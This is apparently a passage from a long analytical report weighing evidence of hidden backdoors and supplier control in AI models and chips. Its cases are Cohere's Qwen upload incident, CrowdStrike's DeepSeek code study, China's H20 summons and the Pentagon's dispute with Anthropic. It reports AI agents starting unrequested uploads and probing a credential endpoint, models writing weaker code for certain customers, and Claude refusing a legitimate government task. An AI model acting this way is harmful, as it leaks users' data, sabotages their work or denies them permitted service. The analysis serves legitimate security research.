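To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere used prefilling. The researchers gave the model the beginning of its own earlier output, including an unfinished command, and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its sandbox had no live keys to return.

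The researchers then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlisted host was a file server belonging to Alibaba.

Most of the second increase follows from the first. A command to save a download has to name something to download, so any competent model will supply an address. If both pairs of percentages count all completions, watchlist hosts made up about one in eight of the addresses before the change (0.5 out of 4) and one in four afterwards (23 out of 92). Their share of the addresses therefore roughly doubled, while the raw percentage rose 46-fold.

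Critics objected that prefilling steers a model towards the behaviour under investigation. Cohere replied that the original upload had happened without any prefilling. That is true and important, but the percentages measure only what the model does once someone has started a network command for it, not how often it would start one itself. Franzen makes the same point about the follow-up tests.

Cohere also published no equivalent results for other models, including its own, so readers can't tell whether a 23% preference for suspicious hosts is unique to Qwen. An American model given the same half-written command might fill in an Amazon address just as often, and few American readers would find that suspicious.

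### Check Point's 64 replays

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the record of the incident and a script for reproducing part of it. Three days after the original post, the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers cut off the recorded command after the test string and before the destination, then let the model complete it 64 times.

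*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 distinct host strings in 64 attempts, some of them invalid and others apparently on a local network. No single string can therefore have appeared more than 13 times, which is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that sends data to one address chosen in advance. The text before the destination was the same as in the original incident, so if it had contained a trigger for a fixed address, that address should have appeared repeatedly.

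The result is weaker evidence of a preference for one company's cloud. Storage services often include the name a customer gives a storage area, or bucket, in the host string, so two different strings can lead to the same provider. KIberblick reports that critics had found Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders among 64 generated addresses, so the model did not always choose Alibaba.

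Check Point also started some completions from an earlier point. Just before the upload, the model had checked whether the machine had either of two common download programs. Swapping the order of their names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with one of them. One would expect such a trivial change to affect the model's behaviour if it was continuing a familiar pattern. But a badly made backdoor could be just as sensitive to wording, so the result does not exclude a deliberate mechanism.

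Check Point acknowledges that both experiments began after the model had entered the tool call, so they can't measure how often the model would start an upload when given an ordinary task.

### Why 300,000 trials

Measuring that would take a very large number of fresh starts. Let p be the probability that a trial shows the behaviour, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row show nothing is

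(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the chance of never seeing it has to fall to 5%. If p is the chance of the behaviour in each trial and n is the number of trials, that requires pn to reach about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If p is one in 100,000, n has to be about 300,000. With 64 fresh trials, the chance of seeing even one upload would be about 0.06%.

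By the same arithmetic, one can infer little from the clean re-run. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 attempts would pass a single re-run 99,999 times out of 100,000. The re-run is evidence against one simple kind of backdoor, in which something in the prompt triggers the upload every time. The 250-document experiment described earlier produced a reliable effect of that kind, in which a keyword made the model write gibberish. But the trigger could also be the date, the state of the machine, or words the model had happened to write a few steps before.

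Cohere's rate is uncertain. Suppose it rests on one upload in 150,000 calls, a hypothetical total chosen to fit "fewer than one in 100,000". The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from about one in six million to one in 27,000. To have a good chance of seeing the upload again, an investigator would need about 18 million trials at the lowest rate in that range and about 80,000 at the highest.

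The rate is also an average over whatever tasks Cohere was running. Tasks that mention downloads may prompt this behaviour far more often than tasks that don't, and in that case 300,000 trials of other tasks would miss it. The most useful experiment would repeat the original task many thousands of times with Qwen and several other models. If each trial cost ten cents, 300,000 trials would cost $30,000 per model, which a government or large company could easily afford.

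### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that Qwen "tried to send data to China" may mean several things. Wes distinguishes between how the attempt started, where it was directed, whether any data was sent, and what the intent was.

The evidence that the model began an upload is good, though most of it comes from Cohere. The published record covers a single incident and ends before the result of the command. One initially sceptical developer reviewed the released material and rated the evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses as strong, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report. Other people had noticed similar behaviour before Cohere did. In August someone reported on the forum Hacker News that a Qwen3.8 model had produced links to Alibaba Cloud storage that nobody had requested, and in September the developers of an agent project logged eleven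 fetches of addresses on one Alibaba host. Constantin mentions both reports, neither of which depends on Cohere's tests.

The model named a storage address in Beijing, but the bucket at that address may never have existed. When Franzen queried it on the day of the announcement, Alibaba's service replied that the bucket did not exist. It might have existed during the test and disappeared since, and Cohere has not established who controlled it, if anyone did. Cohere wrote that on an ordinary laptop the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". If the bucket did not exist at the time, Alibaba's cloud would have received the request and returned an error.

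An invented address can still be dangerous. Cloud customers choose their own bucket names, so a stranger who learned which unused names a model tends to write could register one and wait for files to arrive. The destinations in Check Point's replays varied so much that this would be a poor way to spy on a particular company, but a criminal who wanted files from anybody might find it worth the small cost.

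There is no evidence that any data left the sandbox, which blocked the connection. The payload was a test string. Franzen notes that Cohere's report does not show Alibaba receiving any customer's secrets. The same behaviour may have sent real files from computers with ordinary internet access, where nobody was logging the agent's commands, but nobody has produced such a case.

The behaviour is a backdoor only if someone intended it, and the evidence for intent is the weakest part of the case. Cohere said the behaviour might be left over from training, for example from logs that Alibaba had not cleaned, or might be a deliberate mechanism to "call home". Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, told TechCrunch that the company's own models had also developed strange behaviours, and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

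Most of the outside researchers cited in the press preferred the first explanation. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on TechCrunch's reporting, explains how such a habit could form. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for completing tasks. If many of those simulations saved files to Alibaba's cloud, which would be natural since Alibaba owns it, the model could learn to save files there by default and might occasionally do so in an unrelated task.

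Some critics offered a different innocent explanation, that the model was trying out the activity it had to detect. Kostas, who works in cybersecurity, suggested on X that it may have done this to inspect the resulting logs. He called the action unnecessary and potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. This explanation fits less well, because the task was about downloading and running a script, whereas the model tried to upload a string. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also connected the upload to the wording of the task, but guessed that it was a training artefact.

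The training explanation better accounts for the harmless payload, the bucket that may not have existed, the changing destinations and the addresses at other companies. The Beijing address is only weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose that a deliberate backdoor would always use Alibaba's cloud and that an accidental habit from training would use it half the time. An Alibaba address would then have a likelihood ratio of two, raising the odds of a backdoor from, say, 1:999 to 2:999. A careful spy might avoid the supplier's own servers, which would lower the ratio further.

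A supporter of the backdoor theory can fairly reply that malicious software often begins with a harmless message to test the connection, and that someone designing a backdoor would want it to look like an accident. But almost any behaviour is compatible with a backdoor designed to look like an accident, so the details of the incident give this version of the theory little support.

Alibaba could probably do the most to settle the question by searching its training material for the bucket's name and showing outsiders what it found. KIberblick reports that Alibaba had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. It had been silent for only about a day by then, and companies stay silent for many reasons. A denial without evidence would not have helped much, since a guilty company would deny it too. Users can't settle the question from the weights alone, and computer scientists have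 proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are backdoors no practical test can detect.

### From "cannot tell" to "secretly"

The title of Cohere's post didn't mention Alibaba or China, but its first sentence mentioned Alibaba and Beijing. Cohere also called the test string a "diagnostic file" in that sentence, which is probably why so many headlines mentioned a file. Nick Frosst, another founder, went somewhat further than the post when he wrote on X that "Qwen models may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", since Cohere had tested only one Qwen model in detail. He said in the same message that the cause remained unclear.

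Reuters published *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) the same day. Its headline introduced the word "secretly" and also identified Cohere as a rival. An American radio station ran the story on its website under that headline, and AsiaOne (2026) did the same in Singapore the next morning. The article itself was careful, giving the rate, describing Cohere as a competitor and stating that the company could not determine the cause. Only the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action could justify the word "secretly", and the sceptical developer who examined the records found no evidence that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent.

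Other outlets omitted or misreported different details. The Russian headline of Antipov (2026), *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* ("They asked for an antivirus rule and got a curl request to Beijing"), omits how rarely this happened. Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) gave the rate as fewer than one in 100,000 "evaluations", but Cohere had counted calls, and an agent makes many calls in a single evaluation. If the average were 20, one in 100,000 calls would mean one in 5,000 evaluations, and the mistake would have made the behaviour sound twenty times rarer than it was.

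TechCrunch reported that researchers soon dismissed the fears of corporate espionage. Most of the main objections were published within a day, some in the same articles that spread the news. It is unclear whether they reached people who had seen only a headline, and nobody seems to have measured how many users stopped running Qwen.

These events don't show that Cohere carried out a doubt attack. As far as anyone can tell, it did not invent the upload. It published the rate and included the innocent explanation along with the alarming one. It also gave its critics the material they used against it, though only after they asked. Cohere's commercial interest is a good reason to want the missing comparison with other models, including its own, but a much weaker reason to think the finding is false.

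### Code that gets worse for some customers

An unexpected upload can show up in a network log. A coding model could do less visible harm by writing programs that work but contain a security hole. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from another Chinese company.

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. Its researchers gave the model programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer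 in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike summarised the main result as an increase of up to 50%, which a reader could easily take to mean that half the code was unsafe. The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. This estimate might also be imprecise. If each group had 250 programs, which is a plausible number, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 16 points. Researchers who try many descriptions and quote the largest difference will also usually overstate the typical difference.

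The numbers still matter, since a customer in Tibet would get worse code whatever the reason. CrowdStrike suggested the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow behaviour has unplanned effects on others. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained its model to sabotage anyone. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect official political positions, and a model trained to respond negatively to certain names may carry some of that response over into the code it writes. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require access to DeepSeek's training process or a similar model trained without the political material.

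In October 2026 a study made a comparable claim about another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder, which wrote weaker code for a US contractor. This is closer to what people fear from a foreign supplier, because the contractor would be a plausible target for Chinese intelligence. But there are also more ordinary possible explanations. Mentioning a contractor may lead a model to write a longer program with more features, and longer programs have more places for mistakes. Naming a country or an industry may make the model's code more like old, badly written code in its training data.

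Comparisons could separate these explanations from sabotage. If code for a French or an Indian contractor is equally weak, the word "contractor" is probably responsible. If American models also write worse code for the US contractor, a Chinese instruction is unlikely to be the cause. If the effect disappears when every program has the same length and purpose, the label was probably changing the kind of program the model wrote. A difference that remained after these checks would be much stronger evidence against the supplier, but it would still not show that anyone intended it, since DeepSeek's political training could produce a selective effect by accident.

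Such studies are easier to check than the upload. A few hundred programs per group are enough to detect an effect of eight percentage points, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment in a day or two. Buyers can also scan the finished code for vulnerabilities, and should do so anyway, because DeepSeek-R1 produced serious flaws in almost a fifth of its programs even when the prompts didn't mention politics.

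### What distrust of Chinese models would cost

A decision to stop using these models would affect a large part of the industry. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to March 2026, according to the site's figures, which Cohere quotes. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never use it, but the site also counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen.

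On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this dependence. The Record (November 2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the dependence a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

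Companies that stopped using Chinese models would lose the advantages they gave as reasons for choosing them. A cheap model that works well has a high V in the operator's calculation from the first section. The replacement may also be a model that nobody has tested for unrequested uploads.

A company may not know which products to replace. Cisco, the American networking company, found that some models sold under other names descend from Chinese ones. A hospital could spend money to ban Qwen by name and still have the suspected weights in a transcription service that uses a descendant. It could also replace a descendant unnecessarily, if the developer had trained it heavily enough to remove the original behavior. Knowing that a model descends from Qwen isn't enough to tell whether it still has that behavior.

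Caution is justified even without proof of a backdoor, because an agent that uploads a company's files by accident has still leaked them. Cohere was right that running a model on one's own servers does not guarantee security if the model can issue commands and reach the internet. Zhang advised treating an open-weight model like any other program downloaded from the internet, and told TechCrunch that he was not asking for full regulation. Wes recommends not giving this particular model broad authority to act alone until someone has investigated further.

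The chairs' narrower recommendation is easier to defend than a general ban. In a power grid or a weapons contract, the possible loss L is so large that even a small probability of a hidden fault may outweigh the savings. The case is stronger if removal is slow, as the chairs warn, because an operator who needs three years to replace a model can't wait for proof before starting to plan. But the same reasoning applies to any supplier that keeps its training data and methods secret, as American companies do. Singling out Chinese models requires a further reason, such as the government's power over the company, and the upload attempt adds little to that reason.

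Most other users have less reason to replace Qwen. A shop that uses it to write product descriptions, without giving it access to files or the internet, faces almost no risk from the behaviour Cohere found. Even a company that uses it as a coding agent can usually limit what the model can access, which costs far less than replacing it.

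## Suspected control by the supplier: Nvidia's H20 and Anthropic's Claude

A company that worries about Qwen can keep the model away from its files and the internet. This helps less when a buyer fears that the supplier could switch the product off in a crisis or change how it behaves in the next version. China raised this fear about an American chip in 2025, and the United States raised it about an American model in 2026. When making its accusation, neither government presented evidence that the supplier had ever used such control. Each also had other reasons to quarrel with the supplier, so it is hard to tell how much the fear mattered.

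### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed for Chinese customers after US export rules barred its more powerful products. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and told it to submit supporting documents.

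The regulator's two reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The notice described no test of an H20 and no suspicious circuit or code inside one.

The lawmakers had made such proposals. In May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have location verification. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, told Reuters he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without the proper licence. On 23 July, eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. The remark about experts may refer to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security,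 a Washington think tank. The report argued that leading AI chips already had many of the functions such controls would need.

Tracking and shutdown require different mechanisms, although the notice mentioned them together. To locate a chip, a trusted server can send it a random number, have the chip sign the number with a secret key, and time the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that can be located this way can be shut down remotely only if it also obeys outside commands or stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission.

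The American proposals are poor evidence that the H20 already had either ability, since lawmakers have little reason to demand a feature they think every exported chip contains. They are better evidence that the H20 could gain such an ability later, because an American company would have to obey such a law and might have to change the software that Chinese data centres install on chips they already own. American officials reason the same way about Chinese models.

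### A denial without an audit

Nvidia answered the same day that its chips had no backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US project for encrypted telephones that the government could unlock. Researchers soon found flaws in that chip. Reber also opposed American proposals to make kill switches compulsory.

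His argument is plausible, since a secret switch would do enormous damage to Nvidia's business if anyone found it. But he published no design files or outside audit to support it.

In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, and that Nvidia would offer it first for Blackwell, a newer chip family than the H20's. Nvidia said that customers would choose whether to install the software and that the software could not switch a chip off. The regulator was right that tracking was technically feasible, but the software is not evidence that the H20 had been secretly reporting its location.

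### What suspicion did to sales

Chinese pressure on buyers grew in August. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster published an article calling the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Bloomberg then reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, some officials had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that America did not sell China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

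Nvidia's accounts help separate the effects of this campaign from those of export controls, because the summons came four days after a financial quarter ended. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence rule took effect, then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. It had estimated that the rule would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the quarter to July, when it sold no H20s to customers in China. Export controls explain these losses, since the regulator had not yet acted.

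By late August some Chinese customers had American licences. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million worth, a shortfall Kress blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China. If her estimate was sound, the Chinese campaign cost Nvidia at most about $5 billion in sales that quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because Washington had also demanded 15% of H20 revenue from China and had not yet written rules for collecting it.

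Industrial policy was probably a large part of the Chinese campaign. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after officials concluded that Chinese chips had become comparable. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use domestic chips. A government that wanted to build up Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could have given these orders even if it did not fear a backdoor.

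Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had conditionally approved purchases of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip from the same family as the H20. The approval was odd if officials believed that the family contained a remote switch, though they may have meant to keep the chips away from sensitive work. A month later Kress said Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would allow imports.

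None of this shows that the regulator was insincere. Officials can fear dependence on American chips and also want to help Huawei, and both motives lead to the same order.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The American case involved a domestic supplier. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's language model Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions made for national-security work. The terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the Pentagon had not at first considered these terms a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance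 after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

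On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

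The formal designations followed within a week, under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 procurement law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic (2026) challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington to which Congress had assigned such cases. It challenged the Section 3252 designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

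### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

The Pentagon's risk analysis was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. It was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He called the model a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had become hostile, because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation.

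Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and before the designations Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

A military buyer has good reason to ask what a supplier will do if it disapproves of a mission. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. The company was offering some flexibility, but a commander could easily take the offer as a demand that he ask permission in the middle of a battle.

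Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. The copy of Claude on a Pentagon system is a fixed set of weights, which the company cannot alter, shut down or observe in use. Any new version is a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one. Commercial Claude has a safeguard that can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful use, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and they do not affect the model. These claims all come from Anthropic's executives, but Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against them.

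The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly alter a version before delivering it.

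This argument is stronger than the first on technical grounds, because tests can miss a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon's tests were adequate because the government had submitted nothing to the contrary, though its lawyers could have cited a good deal of research on this limitation.

But that research applies to every supplier of a large model. The operator's calculation in the first section treated the alternative as safe. If the next best tool could be compromised too, with the same loss, the operator should keep the first model while

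V > (p₁ − p₂)L,

where p₁ is the probability that the model in use is compromised and p₂ the same probability for its replacement. With the earlier figures, an advantage V of $2 million and a possible loss L of $500 million, a p₁ of 1% justified withdrawing the model. But if p₂ is 0.8%, the difference is worth only $1 million, and the operator should keep what it has.

The opacity of AI models raises both p₁ and p₂, so by itself it gives the Pentagon no reason to prefer another company to Anthropic. China did have a reason to prefer Huawei to Nvidia, because a Huawei chip, even if it has many faults, is unlikely to contain a switch controlled by the US government.

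### What the government conceded

By the summer of 2026, little remained of the original technical case. The government did not claim to have evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model already in use. It had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, but did not claim the audit had found any. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model.

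The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's order banning contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to notes published by Lawfare, its lawyer said at the 30 July hearing that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the procurement actions listed in the law.

These are concessions for a lawsuit. A party that does not contest a fact may lack the evidence to do so, and an audit that finds nothing cannot prove that a model is clean. But the government was the accuser and had Claude on its own systems, so it was in a good position to find any evidence that existed.

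Only distrust of the company remained, and Judge Lin doubted that even this was sincere. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

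The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter the model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, signing a contract would not have made Claude any safer. Their argument therefore rules out an otherwise reasonable explanation for Michael's email, that the danger lay in the contract terms and better terms would have removed it.

It is also doubtful that a public refusal is evidence of sabotage, because a supplier planning to corrupt its product would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The refusal is much better evidence of a different risk, that Anthropic might openly train Claude to decline certain work. This was the risk that mattered most in the D.C. Circuit.

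### Sabotage in San Francisco, refusals in Washington

Judge Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. She applied a deferential standard, asking only whether the agency's record permitted its decision. But she read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, so the record had to contain some "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit one.

This is a fairly low standard. The government only had to give a reason to expect sabotage from this company in particular, not show that it was likely. Lin found no such reason. In her view, the government's lawyers never explained why an open dispute about terms and one question about one operation made them fear that Anthropic would poison its models. She also found that Hegseth had called less drastic measures unavailable, though nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.

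On the free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin found direct evidence of this in Hegseth's post about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in Michael's complaints about the press. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the criticism, and she held that it had failed. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and had also denied the company a fair hearing before acting.

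The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, starts from Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

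The government therefore needed far less evidence. It was enough that Anthropic decides, through training, what each version of Claude will refuse to do, which Anthropic says openly. The government did not have to show a hidden capability or a plan to deceive. The majority answered the argument that there was no kill switch by saying that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions.

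The appeals court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Lin's order describes one such case in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that Claude can refuse a legitimate government task, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would do so in a military operation.

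The judges filled that gap by citing the stakes. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The majority thought weighing such risks was up to the president and the secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas had called it unpredictable. Both remarks would be equally true of a competitor's model.

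Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the government would have needed evidence of deception, and a restriction written into a contract is the opposite of deception. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier likewise criticised the majority's use of a dictionary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

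Henderson's warning seems logically sound. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could probably cover all of these developers, though the secretary would still have to make the findings the law requires.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic had secretly tampered with Claude. The courts disagree more directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

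If Lin is right about the motive, the first designation comes close to a doubt attack, since officials publicly branded a supplier untrustworthy to punish it. On the D.C. Circuit's account, the second was a buyer's harsh response to a real disagreement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, as it had in earlier cases where a panel sided with the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Axios' *Judge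 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

### What the quarrel cost

Anthropic, the plaintiff, told Judge Lin that it expected the full set of measures to cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since grown. Lin gave this little weight because her own preliminary order had suspended the measures at issue in her court from 26 March.

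The observed effects are smaller but more certain. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

Other companies were harmed as well. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude's work. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed the Pentagon's wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk), a comparison that leaves out the contractors.

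The second designation covers defence work, but its effects can reach further. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This may be sensible for a contractor that cannot easily separate its military work from the rest. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected to the added uncertainty.

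The government lost a tool its staff had been using. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies began to drop it within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on it. Judge Lin's order does not include a figure for what replacing Claude cost the Pentagon. Hegseth had said at a meeting that many other vendors were available, which would make the loss small, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" there. The government's later interest in Mythos also suggests that the alternatives were not quite as good.

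Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, and Amodei had offered to help. The majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a fair reason to want contractors to stop using Claude in defence systems, but not to ban all their other business with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

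### Evidence that could have satisfied each buyer

China could have checked for some kinds of control without Nvidia's help. Engineers could run H20s for months in a data centre with no outside connection and watch for attempts to send messages. Isolation would also block a shutdown command, though not an expiry date built into the chip. Setting the computers' clocks forward might expose a simple expiry date, but not one that relies on a separate counter inside the chip. The engineers would need the design files and the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, to find that kind. Even then they would have to confirm that the chips they bought matched the files, which would be difficult because an H20 has tens of billions of transistors.

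Britain tried something similar with Huawei. From 2010, specialists at a centre that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw examined the company's telecoms equipment. In 2019 the oversight board reported serious engineering flaws and said it could give only limited assurance, although Britain's cyber-security agency did not think the Chinese state had caused the flaws. Britain still banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in 2020, after American sanctions threatened to change how the company made its products. After years of inspection, the British knew a good deal about the equipment they had, but not enough about what Huawei would deliver next.

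China would have had the same difficulty with Nvidia, because an audit could not guarantee that Congress would never require a kill switch. If China's real aim was to support Huawei, no audit would have helped.

The answer for the Pentagon depends on what it feared. The fear of a remote switch was the easiest to test. Engineers could disconnect a copy of Claude from every outside network, confirm that it still worked, and keep the copy as a reserve.

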